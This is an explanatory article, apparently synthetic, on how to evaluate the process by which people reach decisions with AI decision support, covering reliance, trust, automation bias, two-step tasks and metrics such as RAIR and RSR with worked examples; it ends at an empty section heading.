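# Evaluating how people reach decisions with AI decision support, not only how the decisions turn out

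## What can be measured when a person decides with an AI system

A decision support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies and employers use such systems. Many use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to a large number of past cases. People now also take advice from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

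In a typical case, a doctor sees a patient's risk score, considers it along with whatever else is known about the patient, and chooses a treatment. January 2026 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes software that produces such a score, predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Under US law, this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, its maker intends it to let the doctor independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that the doctor does not rely primarily on the recommendation. This condition concerns how the doctor decides, but it covers only the maker's intention. Whether doctors actually review the basis has to be studied empirically, and counting good treatment choices is not enough to establish it.

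Such a count is an outcome measure, which captures the result of a decision, such as accuracy, payoff or error rate. A process measure captures how the person reached the decision, for instance what they checked, in what order, and how they weighed the advice. People can get the same results through different processes. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One user accepts all of the advice without checking it and gets 90 right. A second user checks every case, catches five of the system's ten errors, and wrongly overrules five of its correct answers, so she also gets 90 right. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy cannot distinguish between these users, although the first will repeat every new error the system makes and the second has some chance of catching it.

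### The steps of an assisted decision

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the doctor estimated how many months the patient would live and said whether, at that point, they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future care. The doctor then saw the same case with an added sentence giving a hypothetical algorithm's survival prediction, and answered again.

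Before the doctors saw the algorithm's prediction, 55% of their survival estimates were within a third of the benchmark, a published prognostic index that the researchers had adjusted. Afterward, that share rose by about 21 percentage points, while the rates of recommending palliative care and care planning changed by about one point. The prediction changed the doctors' estimates but had almost no effect on their recommendations, so researchers who recorded only one of these would have judged the algorithm differently depending on which they chose.

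Even the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. When the algorithm gave a range of months, the researchers had centred that range on the benchmark, so a doctor who copied it would have scored as accurate. Accuracy did not improve when the algorithm gave only a comparison with the doctor's other patients. This pattern could result from copying, or from careful reconsideration by doctors who found a number more informative than a ranking.

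Separating such explanations requires looking at the steps between the case and the final answer. The doctor first forms a view of the patient, which is not recorded unless someone asks for it, as Parikh and colleagues did. Some researchers also ask how sure the person is. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with AI advice and rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after receiving it. People do not always have a first view to give. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (2026), a pilot study in which 22 physicians chose antidepressants with AI support, has an initial choice for only 85% of its trials.

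The doctor may then search for information by opening the patient's record, ordering a test or asking a colleague. Software can record parts of this search by logging clicks and page views, and a camera can track eye movements. Written cases like those of the oncologists leave nothing to search for, because all the information is already on the page. Formal models of which source to consult next, and when to stop searching, go back at least to the 1980s. But *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most work on AI-assisted decisions still concentrates on the quality of the final prediction.

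Next the doctor reads the advice. A log can record that the text appeared on the screen and for how long, but this doesn't establish that anyone read it. The doctor may then verify the advice by checking it against other available information before acting on it. This leaves a record if the doctor goes back to the scan, looks up a guideline or asks for a second opinion, but not if the doctor compares the advice with a remembered case.

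Researchers can only infer how a person weighs the advice, most often from the difference between the person's first and last answers. For numerical estimates, they compute the weight of advice, which is roughly how far the person's estimate moves towards the advice, as a share of the initial distance between the two. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that use this measure, others that count changed decisions, and several that time decisions. Time is the most ambiguous of these measures because a long pause may reflect careful thought or an interruption such as a phone call, and analysts have to draw an arbitrary line between the two.

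The decision itself is the best documented step, since a hospital or a bank has to record it. The last step, learning from feedback, may not happen at all. It can be measured only across a series of cases, by checking whether the person treats later advice differently after seeing how earlier advice turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. For the lung cancer patients above, the evidence would take months or years to arrive.

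Real decisions need not follow this order, because a person who starts by asking a chatbot may never form a first view of their own. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most research examines a single exchange in which the AI gives a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it, whereas a chatbot can elaborate, compare alternatives and answer objections over many turns.

### Reliance, trust and related terms

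Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice. It is clearest when the person would otherwise have decided differently. If a doctor already meant to refer the patient and the software recommends a referral, the referral shows only that the two agreed. Over-reliance is following advice that the person should have rejected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that the person should have followed. Evaluators can judge whether a person should have followed the advice by whether it turned out to be correct (outcome-graded reliance) or by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time (strategy-graded reliance). When graded by outcome, the user who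 accepted everything over-relied ten times and never under-relied, while the user who checked over-relied five times and under-relied five times.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Someone with little trust in a system may also use it because their workload leaves no alternative.

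Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Lee and See open with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The crew's failure to intervene is direct evidence of reliance. Lee and See present the case as one of misplaced trust, which is a plausible explanation, but someone would have had to ask the crew whether they trusted the system.

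Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is overall. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, and a person can have either calibrated trust or discrimination without the other. The user who accepted everything may have known that the system is right nine times in ten. His trust would then be well calibrated, even though he did not discriminate at all. The user who checked did discriminate, since the system was wrong in half of the ten cases where she rejected its advice and in only about one in eighteen of the cases where she accepted it.

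Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In yes-or-no cases, the pair beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overruling it. This is hard to do when the AI is right most of the time. A person who rejects one piece of good advice for each error they catch is no more accurate than the AI alone, even if they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

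Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The FDA says it can lead to errors of commission, in which a doctor follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because no prompt appeared. The agency also says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider anything else. Automation bias overlaps with over-reliance but differs from it. A doctor who thoroughly checks incorrect advice and still accepts it has over-relied, if reliance is judged by outcome, but has shown no sign of automation bias.

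### One-step and two-step tasks

Experimenters present AI advice in two main ways. In a one-step task, the person sees the advice from the start. In a two-step task, the person first decides alone, then sees the advice and may revise the decision. Psychologists have long studied advice between people using a judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" receives suggestions from an "advisor" before making the final judgement. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) treats AI assistance as a case of this system.

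A two-step task is useful because it records the participant's answer before the advice as well as after it. In a one-step task, if a participant answers correctly after correct advice, we can't tell whether the advice helped or the participant would have been right anyway. The first answer in a two-step task separates these cases. Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, a two-step task has eight possible patterns, compared with four in a one-step task.

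In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, using an AI tool that showed its confidence in each finding and flagged in red those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start (one-step), and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis (two-step). Final accuracy was 91% in the one-step group and 90% in the two-step group. The AI alone scored 94%, so neither group achieved complementary performance.

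The two groups had similar scores but treated the AI's advice differently. On findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, the one-step group was more accurate than the two-step group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The red flag itself had a large effect. One-step radiologists reported 20% of findings when the AI's confidence was just under the threshold for a flag and 48% when it was just over, although the AI's stated confidence hardly differed. Two-step radiologists reported 25% and 40%. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The small gaps in accuracy may be due to chance because there were so few participants, but the jump at the threshold was clearly larger in the one-step group.

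In this study, people who committed to an answer before seeing the advice used it less. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found the opposite in *Thinking Twice*. They gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers and, in two of three groups, up to three ready-made ChatGPT prompts per puzzle. People without help got 33% right, and people with help from the start got 49%. The third group first answered alone and got 38% right, then got 67% right once ChatGPT became available. This group opened twice as many prompts in total as the group with help from the start. Because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, opening more prompts could only help, and the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

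Expertise may account for part of the contrast. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice from an AI more accurate than they were. To record a first view, the two-step task makes people form one and commit to it, which changes how they handle the advice that follows. Results from two-step tasks therefore apply most safely to workplaces where people decide before they see the advice.

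### How the field measures

The two-step task is nevertheless the norm in research on whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments published since 2018, selected from 729 search results in two databases. Twenty used a design with two or more steps and four used a one-step design, with some using both. Twenty recruited novices, mostly paid online workers, for tasks that ranged from judging hotel reviews to prescribing drugs. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The most common metric was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies measured. Thirteen measured over-reliance, the next most common metric, and only eight measured under-reliance.

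These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches towards it. This selection also partly explains why the two-step task dominates, since several of the qualifying measures require a first answer. Every objective measure for which the review gives a formula is calculated from some combination of the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer, and none includes searching or checking.

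These measures work best when advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that life choices and ethical judgements may have no agreed answer to score against. Even in medicine, a chatbot may offer a sound diagnosis with the wrong dose, and a doctor who keeps the diagnosis but corrects the dose has neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole.

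## Theoretical arguments that results do not reveal the process

Two users with the same score can perform very differently once the AI changes. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. User A accepts every answer and scores 80. User B follows 70 of the 80 right answers and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Overriding a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one, so User B also scores 80.

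Now suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 60% and both users keep their habits. A still accepts everything and scores 60. B still follows seven out of eight right answers, which gives her 52.5, and overrides half of the wrong ones, which adds 20, for a total of 72.5. If the AI had instead improved to 95%, A would have scored 95 and B about 86. Which way of working is better therefore depends on the AI's accuracy.

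Real users may change their habits. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people quickly over-relied on a highly reliable system and under-relied on a poor one. To predict how B would respond to a worse AI, an evaluator would have to know how she reached her 80. She may have checked each answer or never looked at the advice. Someone who worked alone and was right on 70 of the questions the AI got right and 10 of those it got wrong would have exactly B's figures. That person would still score 80 if the AI got worse at the same questions.

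### When appropriate reliance is only accuracy

In a yes-or-no task, appropriate reliance graded by outcome is the same thing as accuracy, although researchers often measure it to go beyond accuracy. People reach the right answer whenever they follow right advice or override wrong advice, and in no other way. Schoeffer and colleagues write this as an equation in which final accuracy is the share of cases where people correctly follow the advice plus the share where they correctly override it. The sum is 80 + 0 for A and 70 + 10 for B.

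Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take this view of reliance. Their table lists four of the eight possible patterns in a two-step task as appropriate under this view, and these are the four that end in a right answer.

Evaluators who count over-reliance and under-reliance separately can tell A from B, but not B from the person who ignored the AI, because the counts don't include what each person would have decided alone.

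An experiment with used cars shows how a single figure can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, a written explanation, or both. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision, which they note is equivalent in a task like this to the joint performance of the person and the AI. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among those who saw everything.

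Accuracy rose mostly because people agreed with the AI more often, not because they judged its advice better. They followed right advice more often (77% of the time, up from 68%), but also wrong advice (65%, up from 56%). Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for what happens when people cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and people follow a share *a* of its advice, their expected accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). When *p* is 75%, every ten extra points of agreement add five points of accuracy. In the car experiment, agreement rose by about nine points, which would account for 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading it could have expected to score 75%, well above all four groups.

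The same problem arises when evaluators compare two designs. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that gives correct advice 70% of the time. People follow half of its advice, and half of their decisions are correct. One type of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they override is also all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would call the explanations equally good.

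### Grading the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a different objection to grading reliance by outcome: the grade depends on luck. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same prediction. Suppose it predicts that both applicants will repay and the loan officer accepts this, but one applicant repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the officer decided.

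In another of their examples, a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. It is plainly sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure. But if the AI then makes one of its very rare errors, grading by outcome counts the person's choice as inappropriate.

Fok and Weld therefore propose strategy-graded reliance, which grades people's reliance by whether they could expect the AI to do better than they would. The loan officer then gets the same grade for both applications, and following the near-perfect AI is appropriate even when it fails.

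The third example concerns skill. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery can expect to get 82% right (the AI's 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%) and Blake 55%. Judged by outcome, their reliance is equally good and close to perfect. Rejecting a wrong answer guarantees the right one in a yes-or-no task but not with 1,000 categories, so people whose reliance is equally good can differ in accuracy. Outcome-graded reliance is thus redundant with accuracy in yes-or-no tasks, and in tasks with many possible answers it does not measure how well people do after rejecting the advice.

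Fok and Weld acknowledge that strategy grading has its own difficulty, which is deciding what information the expectation should rest on. It could rest on the past accuracy of the person and the AI. It could also take in the details of the case. For example, a photographer who knows that automatic exposure tends to fail in snow can override it there. The recommendation itself could count too, since someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and scrutinise only its all-clears. The AI's explanation could also be included, though Fok and Weld think this seldom helps unless the explanation lets the person verify the answer.

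Whether a user relied too much on the AI depends on what information the evaluator assumes he had. Suppose User A would get 70 questions right alone and the AI would get more right. If he knows only the two track records, his best strategy is to accept every AI answer. If he could have recognised a type of question on which the AI usually fails, accepting its answers to those questions was over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets an exact benchmark by calculating how a fully rational decision-maker would have used the available information, but someone still has to specify what that information was.

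Grading a person's strategy also does not reveal how he decided. He may accept every AI recommendation because he has studied the AI's record or because he wants to finish sooner. If the AI is more likely to be right than he is, he gets the same grade in both cases.

### Outcome bias

To grade a strategy, an evaluator has to set aside how the case turned out, and people are bad at this. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died,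 although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

The size of the effect was uncertain with only 20 students. Each student also rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each seeing only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The replication used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

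People can judge a decision by its outcome even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcome. In the replication, most participants thought that outcomes should count, but the 44 who thought they should not also rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96).

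Baron and Hershey's last experiment suggests that the bias can even favour the worse decision. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the four versions, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck for a second draw. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the other student choose for them again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

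None of these decisions involved AI, but a hospital that investigates a death after a doctor followed an AI's advice is in the same position as the students. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when investigators know little about what the doctor knew. It stops being evidence once they have all the information the doctor had. Investigators can therefore rely less on the outcome if they have a record of what was on the doctor's screen and what the doctor checked.

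### Outcomes that miss the aim

Luck averages out over many cases, but more cases don't help if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) point out in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that AI systems predict whatever outcome the available records contain, and that this outcome is often a poor proxy for what decision-makers care about. They call the gap outcome measurement error.

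AI systems often rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are more likely to be re-arrested. Judges sometimes release them anyway, partly because they consider young people less culpable. An evaluator who treats re-arrest as the correct answer will count many of these releases as under-reliance. Similarly, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers assess the risk of child abuse, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they are trying to judge whether the child is in danger now.

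Decisions can also change the outcome. If a social worker opens an investigation and gets the family help that prevents abuse, the records will show that the child stayed at home. A model trained on these records will underestimate the risk for similar families. A worker who investigates such a family despite a low risk score, and prevents abuse, will appear to have wrongly rejected the AI's advice.

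In other cases the outcome is missing. Courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants whom judges release, and lenders can observe default only among people who get a loan. According to Guerdan and colleagues, researchers who account for the missing outcomes find that human decisions predict outcomes better than a naive comparison suggests.

Such errors could change the assessment of User B. Suppose her ten overrides of "right" advice were all like the judges' releases, and she was correct by the standard she was trying to meet. Her true score would then be 90. If her employer looked only at the recorded outcomes, it might press her to follow the AI more closely, which is the danger Guerdan and colleagues warn about. This problem seldom appears in laboratory studies because their typical tasks, such as predicting a house's sale price, have undisputed answers.

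An override may still be unwise. A judge who releases a young defendant may have weighed culpability or misjudged the risk. The court's record of the release and any later arrest would look the same in either case.

### The case for relying on outcomes alone

One objection to evaluating the process is that the way people decide matters only because it affects the results, so evaluators might as well measure the results. Patients, for example, want the right diagnosis, and many would not mind if their doctor got it by copying an AI. Fok and Weld partly agree. They prefer strategy-graded to outcome-graded reliance, but think overall performance is a better objective than either for evaluating a person and an AI as a team. Their ideal is complementary performance.

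There are good reasons to measure accuracy. Avery and Blake differ in accuracy even though their reliance looks identical. Process measures are also easy to satisfy without doing any good, since a user can open every page of a patient's file and think about none of them. Checking is valuable mainly because it should reduce mistakes, so if people who check more are no more accurate over many varied cases, an evaluator should doubt that their checking is worth the time.

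How much results reveal depends on what evaluators compare them with. Ibrahim and colleagues describe studies that test only whether people do better with the AI than alone. User A passes this test whenever the AI is better than he is. Fok and Weld raise the same concern about experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions, because the AI was far more accurate than the people, who may have trusted it blindly. Complementary performance is a harder test, and A can never pass it, because someone who accepts everything can only equal the AI. But B's 80 doesn't pass it either, so even this test doesn't distinguish between them.

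Outcomes are enough to evaluate how people decide when there are many cases, conditions are stable and the correct answers are reliably known. If a company's staff use AI to sort invoices, and the company finds out within days which ones went to the wrong department, it can count the mistakes, provided there are a lot of invoices. If someone's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone will typically shift their score by about four percentage points on 100 cases, but by less than half a point on 10,000.

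Even a large number of cases may contain too few AI errors to show how well a doctor catches them. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a doctor sees 2,000 cases a year. A doctor who catches half of the AI's errors will, on average, make one fewer mistake per year than a doctor who catches none, a difference of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy. In one year out of four, the more careful doctor will miss both errors. If the errors are missed cancers, the hospital has good reason to want the more careful doctor, but it can't identify her from her accuracy.

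Outcomes are also a poor guide when developers update the AI. An evaluator cannot predict A's score with the new version from his 80 with the old one without knowing that he accepts all of the AI's advice. There may also be no score when the evaluator has to decide whether to keep using the system. The survival of cancer patients is known late, and a bank may never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

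Finally, some decisions come with a duty to give reasons. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say applies particularly to automated decisions with significant effects on a person. If a bank refuses an applicant a loan, telling her that its decisions are 95% accurate does not explain why it refused her. A loan officer who accepted the AI's recommendation without reading it has no reasons of his own to give her.

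Fok and Weld consider a related case, in which regulations require human judgement although the AI is better than people. They suggest that the human-AI team might then aim to match the AI's performance, and that explanations could help because they tend to make people trust the recommendation. But if people match the AI by copying it, they are not exercising the judgement that the regulations require, even though their accuracy will be high.

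### Who decides what a good process is

Evaluators who look beyond results need a standard for how people should decide, and the people involved may not agree on one. They may disagree about how carefully to check the AI's advice, for example, because checking takes effort and the person who does it is often not the one who benefits.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, a person receives advice from an AI, chooses how much effort to spend gathering further information, and then acts. The person wants to maximise the quality of the decision minus that effort. The evaluator cares only about the quality of the decision and usually can't see the effort.

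Chen and colleagues prove that AI advice never lowers the expected quality of a person's decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as disease or no disease, even if the person gathers less information as a result. They also show that it can do so when there are three states. Their example is a treatment that greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms patients with a contraindication. A doctor who would otherwise gather diagnostic information before deciding may feel sure enough with the AI's advice to stop gathering information that would have improved the decision, and on average patients do worse. The doctor has still acted rationally, because saved effort counts as a benefit in Chen and colleagues' model.

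In the model, users know exactly how reliable the AI is and draw the correct conclusions from its advice, which is an optimistic assumption. The model still gives a reason for caution about experiments with yes-or-no questions. These often have only two possible states, and a rational user can then check less because of the AI's advice without any loss of expected quality. Finding no harm in such an experiment would therefore not show that there is none for a doctor choosing among several diagnoses.

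Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. The developers of the Allegheny tool did this, perhaps unintentionally, when they chose foster care placement as the outcome to predict. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that researchers find ways to tell whether people override an AI because they misjudge its predictions or because it predicts the wrong thing. The obvious first step is to ask the social workers what they are trying to prevent before evaluating their decisions.

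The law may set a minimum, such as the FDA's condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation, but it leaves open how often and how thoroughly doctors should review that basis. A hospital that wants its doctors to look at the scan before accepting the AI's diagnosis has to tell them so and give them the time, which probably means they will see fewer patients.

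## Choices recorded before and after the advice

Most measures of reliance in two-step tasks come from counting how often each pattern of first answer, advice and final answer occurs.

Suppose two users, X and Y, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, each gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80. The user and the AI are both right on 60 questions, only the AI is right on 20, only the user is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Neither user changes an answer that the AI agrees with. When only the AI is right, X switches to its answer in 15 of the 20 cases and Y in 10. When only the user is right, X keeps his own answer in 4 of the 10 cases and Y keeps hers in 9.

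| First answer | Advice | Cases | X ends up right | Y ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **79** |

Both users score 79, one less than the AI alone.

### Agreement, switching and weight

The simplest measure of how people respond to advice is the agreement fraction:

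agreement fraction = cases where the final answer matches the advice ÷ all cases

X's agreement fraction is 0.91 and Y's is 0.81, but each user had already chosen the AI's answer in 70 cases before seeing it. The agreement fraction is convenient for one-step tasks because researchers can compute it without a first answer, but it includes every case in which the advice made no difference.

The switch fraction removes those cases:

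switch fraction = cases where the person first disagreed with the advice and then adopted it ÷ cases where the person first disagreed

X switches in 21 of 30 disagreements (0.70) and Y in 11 of 30 (0.37), so the AI's advice changes X's mind about twice as often as Y's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) object in *Under what influence* that the switch fraction does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. Some researchers therefore also report accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. Here it is 19 of 30 for both users, so it does not distinguish X from Y.

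For numerical estimates, the counterpart of switching is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first expects a patient to live 12 months, an algorithm predicts 6, and the doctor then says 10, the weight is −2 ÷ −6, or one third. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the prediction, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Like the switch fraction, it does not depend on whether the advice was accurate. In this example, it is one third whether the patient lives 6 months or 14. In a yes-or-no task, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the cases where the first answer differs from the advice is the switch fraction.

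### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person should have switched, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person should have stayed put:

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

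RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

X has a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.40. Y has a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.90. X loses 5 points by rejecting correct advice and 6 by accepting wrong advice. Y loses 10 points by rejecting correct advice and 1 by accepting wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person drops an answer the AI has just confirmed. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measured RAIR, nine measured RSR, eight measured the agreement fraction and eight measured the switch fraction.

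With these two figures, an evaluator can work out how users would perform if the mix of cases changed and their habits did not. Suppose a new version of the AI is worse, so that only the AI is right in 10 cases and only the user is right in 20. X would get 60 + 7.5 + 8 = 75.5 cases right, fewer than the 80 he would get without the AI. Y would get 60 + 5 + 18 = 83, which is complementary performance because it is better than both her 80 alone and the AI's 70.

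RAIR and RSR can also indicate discrimination when read together. A person who can't tell good advice from bad and switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.70. The two will add up to about 1 whatever her rate of switching, and only a sum above 1 suggests that she can tell when the AI is right. The sum is 1.15 for X and 1.40 for Y. Signal detection models separate discrimination from the tendency to switch more carefully, but the sum is enough to catch the common mistake of reading a high RSR as skill at spotting errors.

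In their own experiment, for example, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text.

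RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 72% without it and 69% with it, which is no clear difference. The group without highlighting switched in 30% of the cases where switching would help and in 28% of the cases where it would hurt, so they did about as well as if they had switched at random at the same overall rate. Their RSR was high because they seldom switched, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With highlighting, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, a hint that people in that group could tell right advice from wrong.

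Accuracy followed a similar pattern, going from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice in the group without highlighting and from 53.9% to 56.3% in the group with it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance. Neither group met that standard, because their final accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy before the advice.

Both measures are limited by how few cases they use. X's RSR rests on ten questions, and one more correct answer would move it from 0.40 to 0.50. An AI that is usually right produces even fewer cases where only the person is right, which is presumably why Schemmer and colleagues showed so much wrong advice. The cases also differ from person to person. An expert's RAIR comes from the questions the expert gets wrong, which are probably harder than those a novice gets wrong. A lower RAIR therefore does not necessarily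 mean that the expert is more stubborn.

Comparing groups can still be informative. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used these measures with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI than others, which hurt their performance. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes helped the overestimators rely on the AI more appropriately, but it seems to have made things worse for those who had underestimated themselves. An evaluator who pooled the two groups could have concluded that the tutorial had little effect.

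### The technology dominance view

Cabitza and colleagues proposed a different scheme, the technology dominance view, to describe how far the AI pushes people towards better or worse decisions. It names all eight patterns of first answer, advice and final answer, including those where the person and the AI agree at first. It calls switching from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance", although most other work treats over-reliance as an error. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) present this scheme alongside the older ones in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

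The view replaces proportions with two odds ratios. Let *N* be the number of cases. Let *a* be the number where wrong advice led the person to give up a right answer, and *b* the number where the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice. Let *c* be the number where the person kept a wrong answer despite right advice, and *d* the number where the person switched from a wrong answer to the right advice.

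automation bias ratio = [*a* ÷ (*N* − *a*)] × [(*N* − *b*) ÷ *b*]

aversion ratio = [*c* ÷ (*N* − *c*)] × [(*N* − *d*) ÷ *d*]

A ratio above 1 means the harmful response is more common than the helpful one. X has an automation bias ratio of about 1.5 and an aversion ratio of 0.3, while Y's ratios are 0.1 and 1. Despite its name, the automation bias ratio counts only changed and unchanged answers, so it doesn't measure whether the person stopped searching for information.

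Casolin and colleagues used measures from both schemes in an experiment with 274 people. They compared plain advice with advice that came with highlighted features, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance over plain advice. Explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

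Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because odds ratios use all *N* cases and should therefore be more precise. This adds little precision for X, because his automation bias ratio still depends on the same ten questions, six of which he got wrong in the end.

### Influence on clinicians

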